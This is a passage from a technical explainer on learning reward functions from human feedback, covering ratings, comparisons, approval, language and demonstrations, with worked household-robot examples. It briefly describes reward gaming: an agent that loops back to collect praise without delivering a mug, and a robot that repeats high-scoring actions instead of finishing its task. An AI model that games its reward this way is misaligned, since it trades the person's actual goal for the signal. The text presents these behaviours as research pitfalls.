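Gradient descent on −log P(B) then changes the parameters θ by

η · β · (1 − P(B)) · (∇r̂(B) − ∇r̂(A))

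where η is the learning rate and ∇r̂ is the direction in which a change to the parameters raises the reward fastest. Each step therefore raises r̂(B) relative to r̂(A). The rationality coefficient appears twice, once as a multiplier and once inside P(B). The table shows the factor β · (1 − P(B)), which sets the strength of the push.

| Current r̂(B) − r̂(A) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
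| −1 (the model prefers A) | 0.31 | 0.73 | 2.86 |
| 0 (no preference) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 (the model prefers B) | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

A reliable signal changes the reward estimate a lot when it contradicts the model's prediction, but when it matches the prediction, it can change the estimate less than an unreliable signal would. At β = 3, a reward difference of 1 already predicts the choice with 95% probability, so observing that choice changes the estimate little.

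If all the signals have the same β, changing it only rescales the fitted reward. A reward difference of 1 at β = 1 fits the choices as well as a difference of ⅓ at β = 3, and the behaviours keep the same ranking. β can change the ranking when signals with different values of β conflict, or when the learner has a prior that favours rewards of a certain size.

With the demonstration at β = 3 and the smile at β = 0.5, training settles where their pushes balance, at a reward difference of about 0.74 in favour of B. This difference estimates how much better B is, while the probability of 0.92 from the full update measures how sure the robot is that the rug matters. A single fitted model doesn't show how much evidence it was trained on. If the robot received a thousand independent copies of each signal, the fitted difference would still be 0.74, but the probability would be almost exactly 1.

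It can also give too much weight to a small amount of evidence. If the only data is one choice of B, a larger reward difference always makes that choice more probable, so training without a prior or other constraint keeps increasing the difference. The Bayesian estimate stops at 0.73 for β = 1. Engineers can limit the problem by adding a prior to the training objective and finding the single most probable reward function, called the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate.

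*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) argues for averaging over the distribution of reward functions rather than choosing the most probable one, because the distribution often has several peaks and the highest may represent the rest poorly. It also proves that the policy with the lowest expected loss is optimal for the average reward function. A robot that only has to act can therefore keep only the average, but one that has to decide when to ask a question or how cautious to be still needs the full distribution.

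Researchers who compute a full distribution don't always use it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), on inferring what people want from how they left a room, compares a gradient method that finds one estimate with a sampling method that approximates the whole posterior. Sampling was slower and noisier in initial experiments. The researchers also reduced its output to an average, so the comparison didn't test the main benefit of a full distribution.

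### Why exact updating is rarely possible

A robot that chooses among four directions at each of 20 steps has 4²⁰ possible action sequences, about a trillion. When the feedback is a demonstration, the denominator of the choice probability is a sum over all of them. This sum has to be computed for every candidate reward function, and Bayes' rule then requires a second sum over the candidates. Hoegerman and Losey call the problem *doubly intractable* for this reason. Comparisons are convenient for training large networks because each choice set has only two members, which avoids the sum over all possible trajectories.

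Leaving out the denominator can reverse the conclusion. In an example by Hoegerman and Losey, a robot has to learn whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. Every angle scores between about −12.9 and −5 under the "horizontal" reward, and between about −1.6 and 0 under the "vertical" reward. A person shows the robot a horizontal cup, which is the best choice under the first reward and the worst under the second. At β = 1, the exact calculation gives the horizontal reward a probability of 0.95. Without the denominator, that probability falls to 0.03, because −1.6 is higher than −5 even though it is the worst score the vertical reward allows. The denominator corrects for this by comparing each score with the others possible under the same reward function.

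Hoegerman and Losey group the usual shortcuts by what they put in its place:

- *Ignoring the denominator* is exact only if it has the same value for every candidate reward, which seldom happens.
- *Sampling* estimates it from randomly chosen trajectories and works better when β is low.
- *The maximum* replaces the whole sum with its largest term and becomes more accurate as β grows, because the best trajectory then dominates.

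Double Metropolis–Hastings, a method from statistics, avoids computing the denominator. For each candidate reward, it simulates a trajectory that a person with that reward might have produced, then uses the trajectory in a ratio where the unknown denominators cancel. In three simulated tasks with 100 simulated people each, this method gave the most accurate estimates, and ignoring the denominator gave the least accurate. In the cup example, it took 20% longer than the sampling or maximum methods for the same number of iterations.

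Ramachandran and Amir use a different shortcut for the total over reward functions. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which moves through the space of reward functions and spends time at each in proportion to its probability. It starts from a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a neighbouring one. If the neighbour is more probable, it always moves. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's probability divided by the current function's, a ratio that can be computed without the total. With the rug at β = 1, the walk always accepts a move from hypothesis 2 to hypothesis 1, but accepts the reverse move only 37% of the time. Over a long run it spends 73% of its time at hypothesis 1, which matches that hypothesis's probability.

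A ratio cancels only the terms that the two reward functions share. Ramachandran and Amir fold the denominator of the choice probability into the same constant as the total over rewards, but this denominator generally differs between reward functions and so does not cancel. Their model applies the exponential formula to single actions, scored by long-run value, so the omitted denominator is a sum over only the few actions available in each state. Larian and colleagues write that sum out.

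Each proposal still takes a lot of computation, because scoring an action means finding the best behaviour under the proposed reward. PolicyWalk saves time by keeping the current best policy and adjusting it when the reward changes. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another problem, which is that the walk rejects most large random jumps, while small ones produce samples that are nearly copies of each other. The paper instead uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the distribution to find distant reward functions that are still probable. Variational methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution fitted by gradient descent, as Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) do in *MAVRL* for several kinds of feedback.

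### Assumptions behind the update

The product formula treats all the signals as evidence about one unchanging reward function. If the owner picks route B ten times at β = 1 and then replaces the heirloom with a cheap washable rug, the robot needs to see ten choices of route A to return to 0.5. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person's way of acting doesn't change with time or with what she has seen, which excludes anyone who is still learning the task or who adjusts her teaching to the robot's progress. The update also assumes that the designer knows the choice set, and the peanut example shows how easily this assumption can fail.

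A fixed β also implies that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. At β = 1, the owner picks the worse of two routes 48% of the time if the difference in reward is 0.1, 27% if it is 1, and 0.7% if it is 5. This is plausible for someone who thinks harder about important decisions, but less so for someone who panics over them. Her average loss in the three cases is 0.05, 0.27 and 0.03, so a constant β does not fit the satisficing argument, in which a person always settles for the same shortfall.

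Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated experts whose errors had other causes. One had stopped learning before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were substantially closer to the true reward than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. So the exponential formula can be useful even when it only roughly describes the mistakes, at least for experts who come close to the best behaviour.

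Mistaken beliefs are harder to handle, because the errors they cause don't shrink as the stakes rise or cancel out over time. An owner who treasures her rug but doesn't know that wheels damage old fabric may send the robot over it every day. After ten crossings at β = 1, the reward estimate would put the odds that she cares only about speed at about 22,000 to 1.

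## Evaluations and descriptions

The owner attaches a value to a piece of behaviour when she gives a crossing two stars, and to a feature when she remarks that wheels don't belong on old rugs. The learner needs a likelihood for either kind of signal before it can update the reward estimate. Researchers have proposed several likelihood models, and the choice between them can determine whether a signal raises or lowers the estimate.

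### Ratings

Regression treats the rating as the reward and moves the predicted reward towards it, with five stars counting as 1 and one star as −1. This works if the owner uses the scale evenly and never needs more than five stars. But if she gives five stars to a tidy crossing and later sees an even better one, she can only give five stars again. If the estimate for the better crossing is 1.4, regression lowers it towards 1, even though she gave it the highest rating available.

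Baur and colleagues use the *ordered-logit* model instead, in which a rating only places the reward within a band. The person forms a noisy impression of how good the behaviour was, and a set of thresholds divides the possible impressions into bands, one for each star. With thresholds t₁ to t₄, the probability of k stars is

P(k stars | r) = F(tₖ − r(ξ)) − F(tₖ₋₁ − r(ξ))

where F(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), t₀ is minus infinity and t₅ is plus infinity. F(tₖ − r(ξ)) is the probability that the impression falls below threshold k, so the subtraction leaves the probability that it falls inside band k.

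Suppose the owner's rating thresholds are −1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and she gives two stars to route A, which crosses the rug. If the rug matters to her (hypothesis 1), route A is worth 0 and the probability that she gives it two stars is 0.35. If only speed matters, the route is worth 1 and the probability is 0.26. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.37, which raises the probability of hypothesis 1 from 0.5 to 0.58. One star would have raised it to 0.69.

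A five-star rating never lowers the estimate in this model, because its probability keeps rising with the reward. The thresholds can also be unevenly spaced. A polite owner who gives four stars to anything that isn't terrible has a very wide fourth band, so her four-star ratings carry little information, whereas regression would treat each one as firm evidence of a reward of 0.5.

The designer has to learn the thresholds or assume them. Adding the same constant to every reward and every threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so ratings determine rewards only relative to the thresholds. The formula used by Baur and colleagues also has no β for ratings, so careful and careless ratings get the same amount of noise.

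### Comparisons

For comparisons, most researchers use the *Bradley–Terry* model (1952), which is the two-option choice probability from the previous section, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β · (r(B) − r(A)))).

The model needs no thresholds, so a harsh owner and a lenient one with the same preferences have the same probability of choosing B. But only the difference between the two rewards counts, so rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same answers as −9 and −10. An owner who finds both crossings unacceptable therefore cannot show this by choosing between them, but could by giving each one star.

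Anything the two options share also cancels out. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with two paths past a rug that both end at the goal. The person's choice between them gives evidence about the rug but none about whether reaching the goal matters. A demonstration of the chosen path does give that evidence, because the person could have shown a path that ended somewhere else.

A single click doesn't record how strongly she prefers route B to route A. The formula also has no outcome for a tie, so an owner who sees no difference between the routes has to pick one at random.

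### Three readings of approval

A "good robot" or a thumbs-up comes without a scale or a stated alternative to compare the behavior with. The literal approach is to use it as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a system that counted approval as +0.5, disapproval as −0.5 and silence as 0. It learned useful policies from consistent feedback, but the policies were worse when the feedback was inconsistent.

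A more basic problem is that such an agent tries to collect as much approval as it can. If the owner praises the robot each time it approaches the desk, it can keep backing away and returning for more praise, without ever delivering the mug. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, note that earlier researchers had often encountered these *positive reward cycles*.

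Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2009. It learns to predict the feedback for each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up approval over future steps, so there is no incentive to return to earlier steps to collect more. Ignoring future approval makes sense if the person giving feedback has already thought about the consequences. For example, when the owner praises the robot for turning left in the doorway, she is thinking of the rug it will miss three steps later.

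For the same reason, TAMER's predictions are closer to an action's long-run value than to the reward of a single step, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out. The long-run value, usually written Q(s, a), is the reward from taking the action plus all the reward that follows. A designer who treated the predictions as single-step rewards and added them up along a trajectory would count the clean rug once for the turn in the doorway and again for every later step that keeps the robot off it.

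TAMER also assumes that feedback on an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by hiring online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones, and the workers responded to each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The researchers had scripted the dog's moves. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green, some saw an "alright" dog that avoided the green by a needlessly long route, and the rest saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route.

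The first step of that round was identical for everyone. Workers who had seen the bad dog gave the step 9.8 on average, those who had seen the "alright" dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8. The differences between the first group and each of the other two were statistically significant. People were apparently judging the step against what the dog had done before.

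MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average long-run value of what the agent currently does in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and then carrying on as before. Suppose that driving over the rug is worth 0, clipping its fringe is worth 0.6, and going round it is worth 1. The table shows the feedback this model predicts.

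| Robot's current habit | Over the rug | Clipping the fringe | Going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always over the rug | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Over the rug half the time, round it otherwise | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Always round the rug | −1 | −0.4 | 0 |

A person's feedback on an action can depend on how the robot behaved before. An owner whose robot used to flatten the rug praises it for only clipping the fringe, but scolds it for doing so once it has learned to go round. The owner also gradually stops praising the robot for going round as this becomes routine. A learner that interprets feedback as TAMER does can mistake this fading praise for a falling reward, and MacGlashan and colleagues warn that it may then unlearn the right behaviour.

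The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. An "alright" step by a dog that always behaves that way has an advantage of 0, but workers punished it. They punished it slightly more than they did after seeing the good dog, though that difference wasn't significant. One explanation is that workers expected some improvement after two rounds of training and compared the dog with that expectation rather than with its current behaviour.

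Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback f to change the policy directly, without estimating a reward:

change in θ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

In this formula, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, θ stands for the policy's parameters and α is the learning rate. Approval raises this probability and disapproval lowers it. If the feedback equals the advantage, the algorithm converges to a policy that no small change would improve. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, but people react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, which is six to 24 decisions later. COACH therefore applies each signal to earlier actions, giving older ones less weight. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version that weights past actions this way still converges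 when the feedback equals the advantage.

A learner that does keep a reward estimate can use the same insight. Jeon and colleagues treat approval as choosing what the robot did over what the person expected, and disapproval as the opposite choice. At β = 3, an owner who expected the robot to drive over the rug would have a 0.86 probability of approving when it clips the fringe. If she expected it to go round, the probability would be only 0.23. The robot can't observe her expectation, so it has to estimate it, perhaps from its own recent crossings.

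Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, read approval as a claim that the action was the right one. They assume that the person knows the right action and that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, the probability that the action is right is

C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and two more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that the action is right is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. Bayes' rule gives the same result. Each approval is four times as likely if the action is right as if it is wrong (0.8 against 0.2), so the two extra approvals raise the odds from even to 16 to 1.

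If exactly one action is right, the probability that it is a given action is proportional to (C ÷ (1 − C))^Δ. For example, if C is 0.8 and Δ is −1 for driving over the rug, 0 for clipping the fringe and 2 for going around, the weights are ¼, 1 and 16, and the probabilities are 1%, 6% and 93%. The algorithm, which Griffith and colleagues call Advise, multiplies these probabilities by the ones the agent has learned from its own experience.

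C is a confidence weight. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and below 0.5 each approval counts against the action. In simulations for *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), a trainer who was always wrong helped as much as one who was always right, once the learner knew C. If C is fixed at the wrong value, though, the formula's estimates can be far too confident. With C at 0.8, it gives 0.94 for two approvals and no disapprovals, and also for twelve approvals and ten disapprovals. A trainer who is right 80% of the time should make only four or five mistakes in 22 labels, so the second record is a strong sign that C is too high.

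Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored total reward over 300 games on a scale where 0 is the same learner without feedback and 1 is the maximum. When the trainer labelled every move correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while converting the labels into extra reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the trainer labelled half the moves and was right 80% of the time, Advise scored higher than that method in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but slightly lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17). The simulated trainer made exactly the kind of error that Advise assumes, and Advise was given the true value of C. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Cederborg and colleagues validated the approach with human trainers in 2015.

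Advise would wrongly count the workers' praise for the "alright" dog as evidence that the long route was right. Its labels also apply only to the state in which the person gave them, so approval in the living room gives no information about the rug in the hall. A reward estimate can use feedback from one room in another. Suppose an approval has probability C under reward functions that make the action optimal and 1 − C under the others. With C = 0.8, one approval of going round the rug multiplies the odds of hypothesis 1 by 4, and the robot can apply that hypothesis in any room.

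According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main lesson of this research is that human feedback is not itself the reward. The best way to interpret feedback depends on what the person giving it thinks she is doing, which a designer can influence. In an app, for example, the designer could ask "Was that the best way?" to get the labels that Advise needs, or "Was that better than last time?" to get a judgement relative to current behaviour.

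### From sentences to reward weights

Spoken feedback can be an evaluation, an instruction or a description, often within a single message. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, handle all three by splitting each utterance into a *sentiment*, ζ, which is a number for how positive it is, and a list of target features, f. The kind of utterance determines where the features come from:

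- "Good job" refers to what the learner has just done, so f contains the features of that behaviour.
- "You should have gone to the living room" refers to another action, so f contains the features of that action.
- "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" names its features directly.

They assume the sentiment is the total weight of the target features plus random noise, ζ = f · w + noise, and use Bayesian linear regression to find the weights w. In their experiment, a learner collects coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, and each weight starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The sentence "The light-blue squares are high valued" has a sentiment of 13. With their noise variance of ½, this sentence raises the mean weight for light-blue squares to 12.7 and cuts its standard deviation to 0.7.

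That large update overshoots, since no shape is worth more than 10. Sumers, Ho and colleagues use the same noise variance for every utterance and scale the features so that all three kinds carry equal weight. The system therefore cannot discount a hesitant remark. "I think Yellow is bad" gets a sentiment score of −16, further from zero than the score for the flat statement about light-blue squares, although "I think" usually signals doubt.

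The study paired 208 people online to collect natural feedback. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect shapes without seeing their values. The teacher, who could see the values, then sent chat messages. Teachers evaluated the learner's behaviour in 63% of rounds, described features in 34% and recommended a specific action in 6%. They mostly described features at first and switched to praise and criticism as the learners improved.

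Sumers, Ho and colleagues then recruited 148 more people to teach one of three programs. The "literal" program used the method as described. The "pragmatic" one also assumed that a neutral phrase such as "top left" is a recommendation and that features the teacher doesn't mention matter less. The third was a small neural network trained on the earlier conversations to predict the weights. The literal program earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic program 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their score after each round.

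The first of those assumptions addresses the problem with "Go round the rug next time", which a plain sentiment classifier scores as 0. The pragmatic program would treat the sentence as approval of going round, if it could identify which routes the sentence refers to. In the game, a short list of patterns for colours, shapes and corners of the screen was enough to do this. Household speech needs a much better translator, and Sumers, Ho and colleagues suggested stronger language models as one improvement. A language model might identify the target and detect the hesitation in "I think", but the regression would still need a rule for turning that hesitation into a larger noise variance.

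### How far an instruction reaches

"Go round the rug" settles what the robot should do in this room. "Wheels damage old rugs" also helps in the hall. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied when people use each kind of sentence and what a learner should infer from it. They define the *horizon*, H, as the number of decisions the listener will make after hearing one utterance. A helpful speaker chooses the utterance with the highest average reward over all of them:

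usefulness = (1 ÷ H) × reward now + (1 − 1 ÷ H) × average reward in future situations

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 in the living room and 0.5 on average in other rooms when given the instruction, and 0.8 in every room when given the description. The instruction is better if the robot makes a single crossing, in the living room, but if it also crosses another room, the instruction averages 0.75 per crossing and the description is better.

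The researchers tested whether people follow this pattern by asking participants to guide tourists picking mushrooms. Each participant knew the value of every colour and texture, and could see the first patch a tourist visited but not the later ones. Participants used drop-down menus either to tell the tourist which mushroom to take or to state the value of one feature, such as "spotted is +1". The 99 people left after screening produced 2,772 utterances. They preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four.

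A listener that takes an instruction literally learns nothing about patches without that mushroom, so it chooses at random there. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues compared this with a *pragmatic* listener, which infers what reward weights would have led the speaker to choose that utterance. It also infers the horizon, because an instruction is evidence that the speaker was thinking only of the present patch. Over all possible patches, the literal listener earned an average of 0.79 per choice and the pragmatic one 0.94, compared with 1.75 for always picking the best mushroom. The pragmatic listener earned 0.83 when it always assumed a horizon of 1, and 0.91 when it always assumed 4.

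The whole gain from pragmatic reading came from instructions. It added 0.42 to the average reward after an instruction but reduced it by 0.07 after a description. The model assumes that speakers will say anything that leads the listener to choose well, even exaggerating "+1" to "+2", so its listener gives the stated number less than full weight. But the participants almost always told the truth. At least for simple statements of value like these, a learner would have done better to take descriptions literally and look for the reasons behind instructions.

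Utterances also helped the learner when it later learned from experience. Over 25 choices, a learner without advice lost 12.14 points compared with always choosing the best mushroom. Interpreting the advice literally reduced the loss to 10.23, and interpreting it pragmatically reduced it to 9.55. The gains might be smaller in a real conversation, since these participants knew the exact values and had only 25 utterances to choose from.

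### "Avoid the rug"

A robot that never leaves the doorway obeys "Avoid the rug", but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues discuss a similar instruction, "Do not go into the water". Their choice model captures this reasoning when the choice set consists of the sentences the person could have used, and they note that the model is then equivalent to the *rational speech acts* model of how people understand language.

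Suppose the owner wants one of two things: the mug on the desk without a wheel on the rug, or the robot standing still. In each case, the behaviour she wants is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. She could say any of three sentences:

| Sentence | Behaviour that fits it | Average reward if she wants the mug | Average reward if she wants stillness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid the rug" | Going round, or standing still | 0.5 | 0.5 |
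| "Stay there" | Standing still | 0 | 1 |
| "Go to the desk" | Going round, or driving over the rug | 0.5 | 0 |

Read literally, "Avoid the rug" fits both wishes equally well, so the probability that she wants the mug stays at 0.5. The pragmatic calculation also includes what she could have said instead. At β = 3, she would say "Avoid the rug" with a probability of 0.45 if she wanted the mug, but only 0.18 if she wanted stillness, because "Stay there" would then have served her better. This raises the probability that she wants the mug to 0.72.

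This depends heavily on the list of sentences. If the list also includes "Go round the rug to the desk", which fits only the route she wants, the probability drops to 0.47 because, under the model, someone who wanted the mug would have used the more precise sentence. Real people leave out what they think is obvious, and if the robot is already holding the mug, few owners would mention the desk. A designer can account for this by penalizing longer sentences or by including the robot's current task in the prior. Without this correction, pragmatic reading can be worse than literal reading.

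### A written reward as evidence

A complete reward function is the most detailed description a designer can give, but it too needs interpreting. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward function as evidence about the intended one. They assume designers choose a reward function because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so it is reliable only in those situations.

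In terms of the choice model, the choice set contains all the reward functions the designer could have written, and the grounding function maps each one to the behaviour it produces in the *training environment*, where the designer expects the robot to work. The probability of writing the formula r̃ when the intended reward is r is

P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(β · average r(ξ) over the behaviour that r̃ produces in training)

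Suppose an engineer tests the household robot in a kitchen and writes a reward function that gives rugs a weight of 0. The kitchen has no rug, so the robot would behave the same way whatever the weight. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that the rug matters stays at 0.5. If the engineer had tested the robot in the living room, watched it drive over the rug and still left the weight at 0, that would be evidence that the rug doesn't matter. With only two possible reward functions, one that sends the robot over the rug and one that sends it round, the probability that the rug matters would fall to 0.05 at β = 3.

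Hadfield-Menell and colleagues demonstrate the method in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer has dirt and grass in mind and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The test maps also contain lava on about 5% of their squares, and a robot that optimizes this reward as written may drive through the lava. Inverse reward design leaves the weight on lava uncertain, because no value of that weight would have changed the robot's behaviour in training.

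A plan that maximises expected reward uses only the average weight, so uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. The researchers therefore had the robot draw a sample of plausible reward functions and choose the path that did best under the worst of them. This robot entered the lava less often than the literal robot. The method also helped when they removed the robot's lava detector and gave it only raw sensor readings. It worked less well when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

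*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to designers who write a separate reward function for each environment, which lets them concentrate on one environment at a time. It multiplies the likelihoods of the reward functions, assuming that the functions are conditionally independent. But a designer who doesn't know that wheels damage old fabric will make the same mistake in every room with a rug, and multiplying the likelihoods treats each repetition as new evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own model, which doesn't allow for systematic errors. They tested it only on simulated designers.

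*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the written reward as a random draw that depends on the true reward. Given the true reward, the draw is independent of the environment in which the agent will act, so the written reward provides no further information about the situations the agent will meet.

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that would have been good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would avoid just as it avoids the lava. They expect the robot's uncertainty about the reward to be more useful for deciding what to ask the designer. The household robot could stop at the first rug it meets and ask whether it may drive on it.

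## Demonstrations and corrections: optimal, or trusted to a degree

The owner can also show the robot what to do, by steering it round the rug herself or by pushing it off its path as it drives. Metz, Lindner and colleagues let a learner treat such an instruction as optimal, with a feedback value of 1, or give it a lower value. If instructions are treated as optimal, the learner can learn a lot from a few examples, but it can't allow for mistakes in them. A lower value allows for mistakes, but it can mean at least four different things, which lead to different updates.

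### The case for treating a demonstration as optimal

If the owner's route is optimal, no other route she could have shown can score higher, which gives the learner a set of hard constraints. Jeon and colleagues note that early methods, including maximum-margin planning (2006), used such constraints and penalised a reward function for violating them. Like Ng and Russell's algorithm, a margin method then selects the reward function under which the demonstration outscores the alternatives by the most.

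Suppose the robot can take one of three routes:

| Route | Rug crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A, straight over the rug | 3 metres | 10 seconds |
| B, all the way round | 0 metres | 16 seconds |
| D, across one corner | 1 metre | 12 seconds |

The owner demonstrates D. D can be better than A only if avoiding a metre of rug is worth at least 1 second to her, and better than B only if it is worth at most 4 seconds. So one demonstration bounds the trade-off from both sides, without her having to give a number. A comparison between D and A would have given only the lower bound.

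Suppose that avoiding a metre of rug is really worth 3 seconds to her, which makes D the best route, but on her first attempt she fumbles the controls and the robot takes route A, straight over the rug. The robot assumes A is optimal and infers that avoiding a metre of rug is worth at most 1 second. This rules out the true value, but the robot has no sign of the error because every value from 0 to 1 fits what it saw. She then demonstrates D correctly, which is optimal only if the value is at least 1. Only a value of exactly 1 second per metre fits both demonstrations, so the robot becomes certain of a wrong value.

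With a finite rationality coefficient β, her correct demonstrations can outweigh the mistaken one. For example, if reward is measured in seconds, β is 0.5, and the robot starts with two equally probable candidates, 1 and 3 seconds per metre, the mistaken demonstration favours the wrong candidate by about 5.8 to 1. Each correct demonstration favours the right one by about 1.3 to 1, so eight of them outweigh the mistake.

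### What a value of 0.7 can mean

Suppose a designer gives the owner's demonstration of route B a value of 0.7. The table uses the earlier, simpler example with only routes A and B, where hypothesis 1 (that the rug matters) starts with a probability of 0.5.

| Meaning of 0.7 | After one demonstration of B | After five |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward*: route B is worth 0.7 | Estimated reward of B: 0.7 | Estimated reward of B: 0.7 |
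| *Chance of being optimal*: the demonstration is optimal with probability 0.7 and otherwise random | Probability of hypothesis 1: 0.85 | 0.9998 |
| *Rationality*: β is 0.7 | Probability of hypothesis 1: 0.67 | 0.97 |
| *Loss weight*: β is 1, and training multiplies the demonstration's loss by 0.7 | Probability of hypothesis 1: 0.67 | 0.97 |

If 0.7 is the reward for route B, the estimate will stay at 0.7 even if the owner demonstrates that route a hundred times. Route A could still be worth 0.9, so on this reading a demonstration isn't evidence that the owner prefers the route she showed.

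If 0.7 is the chance that each demonstration is optimal, repetition greatly strengthens the evidence. An owner who cares about the rug shows route B with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, because half of her random demonstrations are also B. An owner who cares only about speed shows it with probability 0.15. The likelihood ratio is 5.67, which matches a β of about 1.73, and five independent demonstrations of B raise even odds that she cares about the rug to more than 5,800 to 1.

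The calculation assumes that each demonstration has an independent 30% chance of being random. The designer may instead think there is a 30% chance that the owner doesn't know the room at all and always steers at random. Five demonstrations of B then give hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.987 instead of 0.9998, because an owner who always steers at random could have produced all five.

The match with β = 1.73 also depends on how much more the better route is worth. If the difference were 5 instead of 1, one demonstration at that β would move the odds by about 5,800 to 1, while the ratio under the chance reading would still be 5.67. The chance reading therefore limits how much a single unusual demonstration can distort the estimate, but it ignores the possibility that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

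A loss weight gives the same figures as β in the table only because the two hypotheses mirror each other. Loss weights and β have different effects when the learner fits a single reward model. Suppose the owner shows route B in three demonstrations out of four. At β = 1, the best-fitting difference in reward is 1.10. Giving all four demonstrations a weight of 0.7 doesn't change that difference, but setting β to 0.7 increases it to 1.57. A loss weight also can't soften a hard constraint. A weight of 0.7 raises the likelihood to the power of 0.7, and zero to any positive power is zero, so a demonstration that the learner considers optimal rules out the same reward functions as before.

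Existing methods differ in which meaning they use. Jeon and colleagues use β. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the chance of being optimal, and its review of earlier work describes some alternatives. ILEED also uses a chance of being optimal and assumes that people otherwise pick actions uniformly at random, as in the table. IC-GAIL uses confidence labels to reweight imperfect demonstrations, so the number is a loss weight. VILD assumes that each demonstrator distorts the best action in a characteristic way, which is a fifth possibility. Metz, Lindner and colleagues leave the choice to the designer.

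### Estimating how skilled each person is

A household rarely has records of how well its members steer robots, so Pan and colleagues estimate numbers like the 0.7 from the demonstrations themselves. They give each demonstrator i an expertise level αᵢ, the probability that any state-action pair in that person's data came from the optimal policy. All the other pairs come from a single suboptimal policy that everyone shares, so people differ only in how they mix good and bad behaviour.

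Their method trains a classifier to predict who produced each pair. Suppose the owner has an expertise of 0.9 and her lodger 0.3, and both have supplied the same amount of data. An optimal action came from the owner with probability 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. A suboptimal one came from her with probability 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125. An action typical of the owner is therefore probably good. If both people had the same expertise, optimal and suboptimal actions would each be equally likely to come from either person, and the classifier could not be used to judge quality.

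The learner has to estimate the 0.9 and 0.3. It starts with random guesses between 0.1 and 0.9, uses them to turn the classifier's output into an *optimality score* for each action, and then sets each person's expertise to the share of their actions that score above 0.5. It repeats these two steps with the latest estimates. The data alone don't determine which of the two policies is the good one, because an owner at 0.1 and a lodger at 0.7 would fit equally well with the policies' labels swapped. Pan and colleagues settle this by asking an expert about a small number of actions, and say one action is enough.

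They tested the method on continuous-control benchmarks, with expertise ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 in one setting and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other. They report that it beat existing methods in both settings and did about as well as methods trained on only the optimal demonstrations. The low-skill result is more striking, because at most 15% of each person's actions came from the optimal policy. However, the method relies on people making mistakes at different rates. If everyone in the house cuts the same corner of the rug equally often, the classifier can't identify it as a mistake.

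The optimality score, f, then becomes a reward for training the robot through the formula −log(1 − f). An action with a score of 0.5 earns 0.69, and one with a score of 0.9 earns 2.30. These rewards measure how confident the learner is that an action is optimal, not how much the owner would gain from it. The robot can earn a high reward by repeating a few actions with very high scores instead of performing the whole task. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that the robot recovers the optimal behaviour only under additional conditions.

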